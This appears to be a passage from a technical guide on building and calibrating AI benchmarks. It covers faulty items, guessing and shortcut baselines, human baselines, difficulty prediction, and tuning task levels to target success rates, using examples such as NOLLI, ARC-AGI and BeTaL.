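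Only the answer that the model reports has to be unique. In Yacht Dice, the model has to find the assignment of dice rolls with the highest total, but it reports only the points from certain rounds. If two assignments tie for the highest total but give different points in those rounds, a model could solve the puzzle and still be marked wrong.

Fixed benchmarks have such faults too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, examined 114 models' answers to about 21,000 questions, looking for those on which stronger models were less likely to match the stored answer. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong stored answer, according to labels that GPT-5.4 assigned after comparing the judgments of several strong models. Others had no single defensible answer, for example because two options were the same. Likewise, if strong systems fail a setting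 of a generated test more often than weak ones do, the designer should inspect that setting's instances by hand.

### How rejection changes the remaining tasks

Rejecting faulty candidates also changes the mix of tasks. Suppose the delivery verifier did require a unique schedule, and the generator made 100 candidates with 6 constraints, 100 with 8 and 100 with 10. More constraints leave fewer valid schedules, so suppose 10, 30 and 60 of them, respectively, have exactly one. The candidates average 8 constraints, but the 100 accepted average 9.

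The designer could fix the average by generating more candidates until each number of constraints has the same number of accepted instances. But the accepted instances with 6 constraints would still be unusual, because those few constraints have to be strict enough to determine the whole schedule. Such strict constraints might let the agent copy the schedule from its instructions, as a very long list of constraints might.

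A generator can also repair a candidate instead of rejecting it. At Medium and Hard, NOLLI's Minesweeper generator reveals cells until only one arrangement of mines is possible. The repaired boards therefore give more clues than boards that needed no repair.

Time limits on the solver cause a different distortion. A generator that discards every candidate the solver can't settle within ten seconds removes the instances that take the most searching, which may be the ones a hard level needs. Building instances around a hidden solution avoids this when the solution doesn't have to be unique. In all these cases, the designer should record how many candidates the generator rejects at each setting and compare the rejected candidates with those it keeps. Li and colleagues note in their survey of agent environments that methods for checking correctness are well established, while methods for evaluating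 diversity and complexity are not.

### Scores from guessing

Once every instance is solvable, the designer can measure how well a system could score without the ability being tested. NOLLI's Kinship puzzle, a multiple-choice task, offers 26 terms, so a random guess is right 3.8% of the time. A program that always gave the same answer could do better if the answers were unevenly distributed. If, hypothetically, one term were correct in 10% of instances, always choosing it would score 10%.

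Guessing changes the shape of the success curve. Under the Rasch model, success falls towards zero as tasks get harder, but on a multiple-choice test it levels off near the guessing rate g:

P(success) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

With four options, the guessing parameter g is 0.25, and a system whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Land and Bikel start with g at 1/2 or 1/4, depending on the number of options, and then estimate it separately for each question. The estimate can fall below the rate of random guessing when a wrong option is especially tempting.

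The guessing rate can also change with the difficulty parameters. Suppose a random delivery schedule has a 50% chance of satisfying each constraint, independently of the others. A program that picks schedules at random would then pass 50% of instances with one constraint, 25% with two and 12.5% with three. An agent's success rate could fall across these settings partly because fewer lucky guesses succeed, so the designer needs to run the baseline at every setting.

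Random guessing also succeeds more often when it gets more tries. In MaxSatSearch, one important condition depends on k variables, and a random set of values satisfies it with probability 1/2^k. With an illustrative k of 8, a single guess succeeds 0.4% of the time, while at least one of 48 guesses succeeds 17% of the time. If k is 4, at least one of 48 guesses succeeds 95% of the time.

For games, a simple baseline is a program that plays at random. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs AI reasoning contests, describes such checks in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper about its set of small games without instructions. It ran random players for up to a million steps to confirm that they could not beat any level after the first. It also mapped the states that a player can reach, which let it calculate or limit the chance of winning by random play. Its threshold for accepting a level was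 1 in 10,000. Random play had a 1 in 355 chance of beating the opening level of one game, but the designers tolerate lucky wins in opening levels because those levels teach the player how the game works.

Another useful baseline is a model given the form of the answer but not the task. In the Easy version of NOLLI's Korean cipher, the hidden texts follow a fixed pattern that allows about 27,000 possible texts, while the English ones are random strings of 20 to 24 letters. Choi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why Llama-4-Maverick, unlike most models, scored higher in Korean (4.3%) than in English (0.7%). Running the model without the coded text would show how much the pattern helps.

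Partial credit needs its own baseline. Choi and colleagues scored wrong answers to the Korean cipher by their similarity to the correct text, from 0 to 1. Two unrelated texts of the same length scored 0.16, because some Korean letters are common. GPT-5.5's wrong answers averaged 0.85, so it had recovered most of the letters. The wrong answers of four weaker models averaged 0.11 to 0.21, about what unrelated text would score.

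### Scores from simple programs

Random guessing is a weak baseline, so a test on which it fails may still have shortcuts. In 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation held a contest on early versions of its games. The winning entry scored 12.58% by using a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then exploring as widely as possible to look for a winning combination.

ARC-AGI-1, an earlier ARC test, had a larger problem. In each task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in a 2020 contest solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but that 49% were solved by at least one entry. Most of the successful entries used brute-force search through combinations of simple operations. The best entry's score therefore greatly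 understated how many tasks could be solved by shortcuts.

Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same format, to resist such searches. A program from the 2020 contest scored 17.0% on the old test and 1.6% on the new one. That drop alone doesn't show that the new tasks specifically resist brute force, because every other system's score also fell sharply. OpenAI's o1-pro, for example, fell from 23.3% to 0.9%.

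Yacht Dice needs a greedy player as a baseline. Choi and colleagues accept only the answer from the best possible assignment, but that answer covers only some of the twelve rounds. A greedy player could choose the right categories for those rounds, go wrong elsewhere, and still give the correct answer. Choi and colleagues don't report how often this happens. Running the greedy player through the verifier at each level would measure it.

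Simple programs can also reveal that a respectable score is poor. In JafariRaviz and colleagues' TreeSearch task, a model explores a branching tree to find the highest reward. Some branches give high rewards early and then level off, while better ones start low. With 48 queries, GPT-5 found 63% of the maximum reward. A few lines of code that chose the next point at random, favouring points just beyond high rewards, found 96%. On MaxSatSearch, GPT-5 reached 78% and a similar program reached 84%. These figures come from one instance of each task, though tests on 50 instances showed the same overall pattern. The researchers ran GPT-5 without its reasoning mode and wrote the programs knowing how they had hidden the rewards. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what newer models could do, but it does show that better search strategies than GPT-5's exist for these tasks.

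A weak language model is a good final check for shortcuts, since its success at a hard level would suggest that one exists. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 1.5% across all of NOLLI. This makes a widespread shortcut unlikely but doesn't rule out one that only a stronger model would find.

### A level that every competent system should pass

Low scores at the hard end are easier to interpret if the test also has a level that any competent system should pass nearly every time. In the delivery test, this level could have one order, no constraints and no irrelevant records. If an agent fails it, the cause is probably something other than poor scheduling, such as an unclear prompt, a broken booking tool, a parser that misreads the agent's reply, or a verifier that rejects valid schedules.

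NOLLI's Easy level is too hard to test whether a model can read the prompt and format an answer, because even the reference model fails about a quarter of its instances. Two of the models that scored below 3% overall, Mi:dm-2.0 and EXAONE-3.5, also had a lower output limit of 14,336 tokens, compared with 32,768 for most others. A very easy level would show whether these two models could handle the prompt and answer format, and counting the replies that hit the limit would show whether it contributed to their scores.

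Qwen3.5-27B solved none of the original Korean cipher instances, but it solved 92–98% when Choi and colleagues replaced the cipher with a single step that reverses the text. The model could therefore follow the instructions and return Korean text in a form the verifier accepted, so its failures on the original puzzle probably came from the cipher operations.

The number of attempts determines how strong this evidence is. If a system's true success rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent attempts in a row is p^n. The lowest rate that remains plausible at one-sided 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

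lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 successes in 30 attempts, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.905. The results support a true rate above about 90%, but not a claim that the system never fails. It takes 59 straight successes to support a rate above 95%, and 299 to support one above 99%. A single failure in 30 attempts lowers the bound to about 85%. A similar calculation gives an upper limit for a system that never succeeds. The attempts should use different instances, because 30 successes on the same delivery order are weak evidence about other orders.

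Very short tasks can miss faults that appear only in long runs. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that this made GPT-5.6 Sol lose earlier observations. It also reports that the model's score tripled when OpenAI kept its reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general settings of this kind as fair. He objected only to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

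That distinction matters because a harness can also supply the solution strategy. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. The model could therefore read the screen and send valid actions in the first game, but the harness's help didn't carry over to every game. For the delivery test, a designer could add a must-pass instance that is long but simple, such as 100 orders with no constraints. Failure on it would point to memory handling or step limits rather than difficult scheduling.

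### Human baselines

Human testers' scores depend on who the testers are and the conditions they work under. For ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden tasks and together solved all of them. *H-ARC* (2024) recruited online workers for the public tasks, 784 for one set and 948 for another. Each worker received $10, plus $1 if they solved one randomly selected task and described the solution adequately. Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person on candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2, paying them $115–150 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each task solved.

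Some studies report an average and others a typical successful player. *VISTA* (2026), which compares AI agents with people on three benchmarks, uses a different kind of human score for each:

- For ARC-AGI-3, it uses the median number of actions among first-time players who finished a level.
- For a collection of games called AI GameStore, it uses the median score of the people who played each game, drawn from 106 online recruits.
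- For visual puzzles from Baby Vision, it uses the average accuracy of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree.

The ARC-AGI-3 score leaves out everyone who gave up on the level. If 4 of 10 players finish, the baseline is the third-best finisher, who did better than most of the ten.

Practice and equipment also affect the comparison. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) first gave people two extremely simple tasks, with unlimited attempts, as a must-pass level where they could learn the interface. People and AI systems should also have comparable tools, because a person who schedules deliveries on a map is not doing quite the same task as an agent that reads database records one at a time.

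Paying people for each success encourages effort, but it can also encourage them to skip hard tasks. In the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, which also paid $5 per success, a small group rushed through the games and abandoned difficult ones, and the organisers excluded their sessions. Other players also stopped early, so human failure rates reflect patience as well as ability. Players had about 20 minutes per game, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones.

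Which of these early exits count depends on the definition of an attempt. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of an ARC-AGI-2 task that lasted more than 5 seconds, but required more than 30 actions for an ARC-AGI-3 game. Suppose 100 people open a delivery task, 20 leave within a minute, and 60 of the rest solve it. The success rate is 60% if the early leavers count and 75% if they don't, so a report should give both numbers.

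### Easy for people and easy for models

The human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 depends on which puzzles are counted and how the results are combined. At its launch in March 2025, human testers averaged 60%, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. In a later paper covering testing up to May 2025, Chollet and colleagues report a success rate of 62% for all candidate puzzles and 66% for those in the final test. The 66% rises to 75% when they group the results by task. They also state that people can solve 100% of the tasks, because at least two testers solved each one, but this describes the testers as a group, and an individual would usually score lower.

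The two-person rule is a lenient test of solvability. If 20% of people can solve a task and ten try it, at least two will succeed 62% of the time. With only two testers, both will succeed 4% of the time. ARC-AGI-2 had between 2 and 10 testers per task, so whether a difficult task was kept could depend on how many people tried it.

ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark with the phrase "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", and the early model scores fit that description. OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1% at launch. Its o3-mini, at the high setting, scored 0.0% in eWeek's report and 3.0% in Chollet and colleagues' table from May, a difference of about four tasks out of 120. Chollet and colleagues advise against reading much into scores below 5%.

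In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The tasks had been nearly impossible for models in early 2025 and were now easy for this one, though they were no easier for people. The difficulty of ARC-AGI-3 for models fell even faster. When it launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% on a scale that compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

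Tasks that are easy for people may be hard for models, and vice versa, so a designer has to measure difficulty for both. Human results can show that the instructions make sense and that a task is possible without special training, but they can't identify a level that every competent model should pass. In the delivery test, people might find it obvious that two addresses are on the same street, while an agent has to infer it from coordinates. But the agent might easily check 500 order numbers, a task long enough for a person to lose concentration. To choose the must-pass level, the designer should run several models with working harnesses on the simplest settings and keep the settings that nearly all the models pass.

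## Tuning a task to a target success rate

Once a test has a level that nearly every competent system passes, the designer needs harder levels with intermediate success rates. The designer can't find those levels from the generator's parameters alone, because a task can get harder while its visible size stays the same or shrinks. The direct method is to choose a target success rate, run a model, and adjust the settings until the measured rate is close to the target. Each run costs money, especially for agents that take many steps, so the designer may first want to estimate difficulty without running a model.

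### Predicting difficulty before any run

Krsteski and Meyer tested how well such estimates work for agent tasks. They collected the results of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks in areas such as coding, mathematics and web navigation. They fitted a Rasch difficulty to each task, then trained a regression to predict that difficulty from information available before any agent attempts the task.

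Much of this information comes from a language model's response to the task description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes some reasoning about the task, and a small model then reads that reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point, a program calculates the entropy of the small model's predictions for the next token:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible, so it may be higher for tasks that are harder to reason about. The full predictor uses the entropy from five small models, the disagreements between those models, the structure of the task description, facts about the benchmark, and an embedding of the reasoning, which is a list of numbers representing its meaning.

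Krsteski and Meyer compared the predicted ranking of tasks with the fitted one. A rank correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated:

| Information used | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

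In a related comparison, a similar predictor picked the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark about 68% of the time if it had already learned from other tasks in that benchmark, and about 60% of the time if it had not. Guessing would be right half the time.

Krsteski and Meyer estimate that computing the features needed to make predictions for 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, while running each task 10 times takes about 100 million if an average run uses 100,000. A designer with hundreds of candidate tasks could therefore use the predictions to decide which to run first. But the predictions are too inaccurate to tune a task to a chosen success rate, particularly in a new benchmark, which has no results to learn from.

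### How a predictor that knows nothing can score well

Earlier work on coding tasks judged difficulty predictors by AUC ("area under the curve"). Each attempt's score is the agent's fitted ability minus the task's predicted difficulty. AUC is the share of all pairs of one successful and one failed attempt in which the successful attempt has the higher score. Random scores would give about 0.5.

A predictor that gives every task the same difficulty still reached an AUC of 0.715 on Krsteski and Meyer's data. Such a predictor can separate successes from failures only by the agents' abilities, and strong agents produce more of the successes. Suppose a strong agent passes 80 of 100 tasks and a weak one passes 40 (illustrative numbers). The strong agent then accounts for two-thirds of the successes and a quarter of the failures. If we pair a random success with a random failure, the success comes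 from the strong agent and the failure from the weak one half the time. Both come from the same agent in another 42% of pairs, and these ties count as half. The AUC is therefore 0.71, even though the predictor has no information about the tasks.

Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, even though all tasks within a benchmark still had the same difficulty. Using the fitted difficulties themselves gave an AUC of 0.937. A high AUC may therefore come mostly from differences between agents or between benchmarks, so a designer who wants to order the settings of one generator should look for the rank correlation within a single benchmark.

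### Gaps between predicted and observed difficulty

Predictions can also help find faulty tasks after the runs. Krsteski and Meyer subtract the predicted difficulty from the observed one, measuring both in standard deviations within the benchmark. A large positive gap, or residual, means that agents failed more often than predicted from the task description, perhaps because the task is impossible or the verifier is too strict. A large negative residual means that the task was unexpectedly easy, perhaps because the models had seen it in training.

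The residuals for the two SWE-bench Verified tasks described earlier had the expected signs, +1.41 for the faulty task and −0.56 for the familiar one. But the predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both tasks, close to the benchmark's average. The residuals are therefore almost the same as the observed difficulties, and these examples don't show that the prediction helped. A better test would rank all the audited tasks by residual and check whether the faulty ones come nearer the top than when ranked by observed difficulty alone.

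A correlation of 0.4 leaves about 84% of the variation in ranks unexplained, so most large residuals will be ordinary prediction errors. A large residual is therefore only a reason to inspect a task.

The method should work better for a generator whose parameters predict difficulty well. In the delivery test, the equation fitted earlier predicted a success rate of 25% for 10 deliveries, 4 constraints and 20 irrelevant records. If the measured rate were 2% instead, the setting would be 2.8 units harder than predicted, the same as adding 9 constraints (all values illustrative). A missing instruction or a broken verifier would then be a more likely cause than a small error in the equation.

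### Asking a language model to judge difficulty

A simpler screen is to ask a language model how hard a task is. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,443 multiple-choice questions from a reading and writing test for college admission, each already labelled easy, medium or hard. It measured agreement between the model's ratings and these labels with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises confusing easy with hard more than confusing neighbouring levels.

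GPT-4.1 gave the best result from prompting, 0.578. ConvBERT, a much smaller language model trained on labelled questions from the same test, reached 0.625. The comparison used 217 questions, so the difference may be due to chance, but the smaller model was at least competitive.

Some newer models did worse because they rated questions as too easy. With its default settings, GPT-5 labelled none of the hard questions hard and 57% of them easy. GPT-5.4 labelled under 5% of them hard. GPT-5's labels still had a rank correlation of 0.457 with the true ones, so it ordered the questions partly correctly but placed them too low on the scale. Telling it to answer as a weak student raised its kappa from 0.136 to 0.433 on a slightly different set of questions, though the instruction had mixed results across models.

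These labels describe what students find hard. *ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tailor questions to other models. In each session, an asker model gives two solver models four trial mathematics questions and sees summaries of their answers. It then writes a final question and succeeds if exactly one solver gets it right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of five askers, succeeded in 44.9% of sessions, and the worst in 25.2%. The less successful askers wrote more questions that both solvers could answer. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst when both solvers were strong, because the questions then had to be hard and the solvers differed little in ability.

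Each solver answers the final question only once, so chance affects these scores. If both solvers have a 50% chance on a question, then half the time exactly one will be right, even though the question doesn't separate them. A question that one solver answers correctly 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time would count as a success in only 82% of sessions. The 44.9% is therefore not the share of questions that reliably separate the two solvers.

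### NOLLI's calibration protocol

Because estimates made in advance are this unreliable, Choi and colleagues set NOLLI's levels by measurement. Their protocol has these steps:

1. Choose a reference model. They used Gemini 3 Flash at medium reasoning effort, which was strong enough to solve the puzzles and cheap enough to run many times.
2. Set a target band for each level. Easy is 75%, Medium 50% and Hard 25%, each plus or minus 10 percentage points.
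3. Choose which generator parameters to vary, and try a range of values.
4. Run the reference model on 100 instances at each level and measure its success rate.
5. Adjust the parameters and repeat until every level is inside its band and neighbouring levels are at least 10 points apart.

The bands are only 5 points apart, so without the last condition, an Easy level at 66% and a Medium level at 59% would both qualify even though the difference between them might be noise.

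In the delivery test, suppose the reference model passes 25% of instances with 10 deliveries, 4 constraints and 20 irrelevant records, and the designer needs a Medium level. The fitted equation gives this setting a difficulty of 1.1. Cutting the deliveries to 6 and the constraints to 2 would lower the difficulty to −0.1 and raise the predicted success rate to about 52%. The designer would run 100 instances at the new setting and adjust it again if the measured rate fell outside 40–60%. The equation saves runs because each new setting starts close to the target, but the designer should still use the measured rate to judge whether a setting is acceptable.

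NOLLI has 75 levels across 25 tasks, counting the English and Korean versions of a puzzle as separate tasks. The reference model's success rate was inside the band for 72 of the levels. Choi and colleagues tuned 51 levels directly, and all 51 met their targets because the tuning continued until they did.

The other 24 levels are more informative. They are the Korean versions of eight puzzle types that can be translated without changing the puzzle, and they use the settings tuned in English. Twenty-one were inside their bands, and three were too easy by 2 to 7 points. In Number Baseball, for example, the reference model passed 42% of the Korean Hard instances, compared with 32% of the English ones. Choi and colleagues did not retune these three levels, because the English and Korean puzzles would no longer have matched.

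### How many instances a calibration needs

A success rate measured on a limited number of instances has a sampling error. If p is the measured rate and n is the number of instances, the true rate will usually lie within this range (the approximate 95% confidence interval):

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 50% measured on 100 instances, the square root is 0.05, so the range is about 40–60%. On 25 instances it is about 30–70%. Halving the range takes four times as many instances:

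| Instances | Range for a measured 50% | Range for a measured 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30–70% | 58–92% |
| 50 | 36–64% | 63–87% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 67–83% |
| 400 | 45–55% | 71–79% |
| 1,000 | 47–53% | 72–78% |

With 100 instances, the uncertainty range around a measured success rate of 50% is as wide as NOLLI's Medium band. A level measured at 50% is therefore probably inside the band, but one measured at 59% could easily have a true rate above 60%.

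These numbers are for attempts that each use a different instance. If a model always solves some delivery instances and always fails the others, running 25 of them four times each gives a range as wide as running those 25 once each. A generator can produce new instances with almost no effort, so calibration should usually use more instances, run once each, instead of repeating a few.

Knowing the sampling error also helps in judging whether a calibrated setting keeps its difficulty. Choi and colleagues generated 50 new instances for each of 24 levels across six puzzle types and ran the reference model again. Its success rate stayed inside the band for 20 levels and missed it by 1 to 7 points for the other four. Easy, Medium and Hard stayed in order for every task.

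Four misses are close to what sampling error alone would produce. Even if every true rate were exactly 75%, 50% or 25%, about one in nine samples of 50 instances would fall outside the band, or two or three of the 24 levels. One of the four misses, Korean Cryptarithmetic at Easy, was already at the edge of its band in the original calibration, at 85%, and measured 92% on the new instances. Across all 24 levels, the new and old rates differed by 6 points on average, which is about how much samples of 50 and 100 instances with the same true rate would differ. The check therefore gives no sign that new instances are systematically easier or harder, though it covers only 8 of NOLLI's 25 tasks and couldn't detect small changes.

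### Letting a language model choose the settings

In NOLLI's protocol, a person decides what to change after each round. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) gives that job to a language model. The method, BeTaL, starts with a description of the task, a list of parameters and their allowed values, and a target success rate. In each round, a designer model proposes a setting and explains its choice. A program corrects any value outside the allowed range, the generator produces instances, and the target model attempts them. The designer model then receives a summary of the settings tried so far and their success rates, and proposes another. After ten rounds, BeTaL returns the setting whose measured success rate was closest to the target.

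Dsouza and colleagues tested the method on three generators, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the target model:

- In arithmetic sequences, the model has to find operations that turn one number into another.
- In spatial reasoning, it tracks pieces on a board while the pieces and the board move and rotate.
- In the airline part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, an agent books flights for a simulated customer. The parameters include the numbers of actions, passengers and bags.

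The experiments used target rates of 90%, 75%, 50% and 25%, and each was repeated three times. The main comparison was with a random search that also got ten rounds. Half the time it drew a random setting, and half the time it slightly changed one that had already come within 10 percentage points of the target.

This table gives the average distance from the target, in percentage points, with GPT-5 as the designer model. The last two columns come from new instances generated after the search, with 95% confidence intervals:

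| Generator | BeTaL, during the search | BeTaL, new instances | Random search, new instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic sequences | 5.8 | 9.0 ± 8.5 | 13.1 ± 11.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.4 | 5.3 ± 12.8 | 8.4 ± 10.5 |
| τ-bench airline | 5.3 | 13.2 ± 10.3 | 21.3 ± 10.6 |

On new instances, BeTaL came about 1.5 times closer to the target than random search did. Dsouza and colleagues report an improvement of 2 to 4 times over their baselines, but that depends on the baseline and the designer model. Some of their other baselines did much worse than random search on spatial reasoning, missing the target by about 30 points. With Claude Opus 4.1 as designer, BeTaL was 2.8 times closer than random search on the airline tasks but only 1.1 times closer on the other two. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so even the 1.5 figure is uncertain, although BeTaL had the smaller average distance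 for all three generators and all three designer models.

The experiments give clearer evidence that the designer model needs to see measured results. Without feedback, GPT-5 proposed settings that missed the target by 28 points on arithmetic sequences, 45 on spatial reasoning and 24 on the airline tasks. Choosing a setting at random missed by 21, 25 and 37 points, so GPT-5 did worse than chance on the first two. This fits the evidence from Wang and colleagues that strong models are poor at judging difficulty in advance.

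No search can reach a target outside the generator's range. On spatial reasoning and the airline tasks, 90% was the hardest target for BeTaL to reach, perhaps because few of the available settings were easy enough. On arithmetic sequences, the hardest target was 25%. Each operation there uses the same number twice, so subtraction always gives 0 and division gives 1. Many sequences then lead to the same answer, which makes a correct one easier to find. Before a search, a designer can run the easiest and hardest settings to check that the target lies between their success rates.

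### Why the chosen setting looks better during the search

BeTaL's settings were closer to their targets during the search than on new instances. On the airline tasks with GPT-5 as designer, the average distance grew from 5.3 to 13.2 points, although the settings and the target model had not changed. It grew because a search that keeps the best of ten noisy measurements tends to keep one that noise happened to bring closer to the target.

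Suppose a designer wants a delivery setting with a 50% success rate and tries ten settings, each with a true rate of 60%. With 25 instances per setting, each setting has about a 19% chance of a measured success rate of 48% or 52%, the closest possible values to 50%. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 88%. If the designer picks the setting measured closest to 50%, the reported rate will therefore usually be within 2 points of the target, even though the true rate is 10 points away.

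The effect is larger with small samples. Dsouza and colleagues used 10 instances per round for arithmetic sequences, 30 for the airline tasks and 250 for spatial reasoning. With 10 instances, a measured rate can only be a multiple of 10%, so it can never be exactly 25% or 75%.

They used more instances for the final measurements (75, 50 and 500 respectively), but these were also noisy. On 50 instances, a setting that matched its target perfectly would still appear to miss it by nearly 5 points on average. Some of the 13.2 points on the airline tasks is therefore noise, but the confidence interval, about 3 to 24 points, is too wide to determine how much.

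NOLLI's protocol has the same weakness in a milder form, because adjustment stops once a level's measured success rate falls inside its band. If a setting's true success rate is 62%, there is almost a 40% chance that its measured rate on 100 instances will be 60% or less, and trying several such settings makes it likely that one will pass.

The designer can avoid this bias by running the chosen setting on new instances and reporting only that result. If the success rate at the delivery setting is 59% on 400 new instances, the designer can publish it as a 59% level or adjust the setting and test again. Repeating the final test until the result is 50% would make the test part of the search, and the bias would return.

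Fitting a curve to all the settings also reduces the problem. In the delivery example, ten settings with 25 instances each give 250 attempts, and a regression on all of them would estimate a success rate near 60% for every setting. The setting where the system scored 50% by luck would therefore not stand out. Adaptive tests, which choose each task based on earlier results, rely on the same kind of fitted curve.

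### Sorting finished tasks by measured success

A designer can also leave the tasks as they are and sort them into levels afterwards. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MOBILEGYM*, do this for 256 task templates on a simulated smartphone, where an agent sees screenshots and operates apps. They ran eight reference models and averaged each template's success rate and progress, which is the share of its subtasks that the agent completed:

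| Level | Average success | Average progress | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | at least 75% | at least 75% | 20 |
| L2 | at least 25% | at least 50% | 73 |
| L3 | any | at least 25% | 83 |
| L4 | all remaining templates | | 80 |

Each template goes into the first level whose conditions it meets. Wu and colleagues measure progress as well as success, so they can separate templates that almost no model completes from one another. A template goes into L3 if agents usually finish half the subtasks, and into L4 if they finish almost none.

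Sorting needs no repeated adjustment, since the results come from runs the designer would probably do anyway. It also works for tasks with no adjustable parameters. But the designer has to accept whatever mix of difficulties it produces. Only 20 of MobileGym's templates are in L1, so success rates at that level have a large sampling error. NOLLI, by contrast, has 100 instances at every level and can generate more.

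Success fell from L1 to L4 for all nine agents that Wu and colleagues tested. Most of those results were also used to set the levels, so the decline is weaker evidence than it seems. If the reference models were unlucky on a template, it goes into a harder level, and the same runs then lower that level's reported success rate. Running the reference models again would probably bring the levels' success rates somewhat closer together. An agent whose results were not used to sort the templates provides a fairer test, and Wu and colleagues kept Qwen3-VL-4B, the model they later trained, out of the reference group. They describe the levels as diagnostic groups rather than fixed properties of the tasks.

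L4 still separates the strongest agent from the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 21.9% of these tasks, no other proprietary model passed more than 6.2%, and the open models specialised for phone and computer screens passed at most 1.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the reference models, so its own successes moved some templates out of L4. That would make its L4 score lower than its score on hard tasks chosen without it.

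### Using the levels with other models

A difficulty level tuned on one model is useful for others if the order of the levels stays the same. Choi and colleagues checked this on 25 tasks for the 12 NOLLI models that scored above 3% overall. Success fell from Easy to Medium and again from Medium to Hard in 255 of the 300 model-task pairs, or 85%. Counting ties raises this to 94%.

Some of the exceptions are clear reversals. On Kinship, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 59% of instances at Easy, 54% at Medium and 77% at Hard. Perhaps the extra conversation at Hard distracted the reference model more than it distracted Opus 4.8, which benefited from the shorter chains of relations.

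The success rates themselves often don't carry over. GPT-5.5 averaged 84.9% across NOLLI, compared with 52.3% for the reference model, so levels that test the reference model across its whole range are mostly easy for GPT-5.5. Choi and colleagues also retuned four tasks for two other reference models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and ran all three models on the results. These are three of the eight sets of levels, with success rates at Easy, Medium and Hard:

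| Puzzle and the model it was tuned for | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph, Qwen3.5-27B | 79 / 57 / 32% | 74 / 46 / 27% | 64 / 38 / 19% |
| English cipher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73 / 11 / 6% | 47 / 15 / 14% | 82 / 55 / 21% |
| Korean cipher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98 / 95 / 35% | 11 / 18 / 0% | 73 / 60 / 20% |

All three models kept the same order of levels in seven of the eight sets. The exception was the Korean cipher tuned for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better at Medium than at Easy. Some of the other orderings are fragile. For example, Qwen3.5-27B's success rates of 15% and 14% on the English cipher differ by one instance out of 100.

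The causal graph task's original settings already put Qwen3.5-27B's success rates inside all three target bands, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was a little weaker at every level. Under the Rasch model, a weaker system's log-odds of success should be lower by the same amount at each level. At Medium, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's log-odds were 0.33 lower than Qwen3.5-27B's, which would predict success rates of about 67% at Easy and 21% at Hard. The measured rates were 64% and 19%. A designer who had Qwen3.5-27B's rates could therefore have estimated DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rates at all three levels by testing it at just one.

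The same calculation fails for the English cipher. Gemini 3 Flash was 2.3 below DeepSeek-V4-Flash at Medium, which would predict a pass rate of about 32% at Easy, but it passed 73%. Going from Easy to Medium made the task much harder for Gemini 3 Flash than for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so no single difference in ability describes the two models. Detecting this in a new model requires measuring it at two or more levels.

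Dsouza and colleagues tuned BeTaL's settings on o4-mini, then used the same settings to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the airline tasks, these two models came about as close to the target success rates as o4-mini did. On arithmetic sequences and spatial reasoning, they missed the targets by more, though the levels meant to be harder generally were harder.

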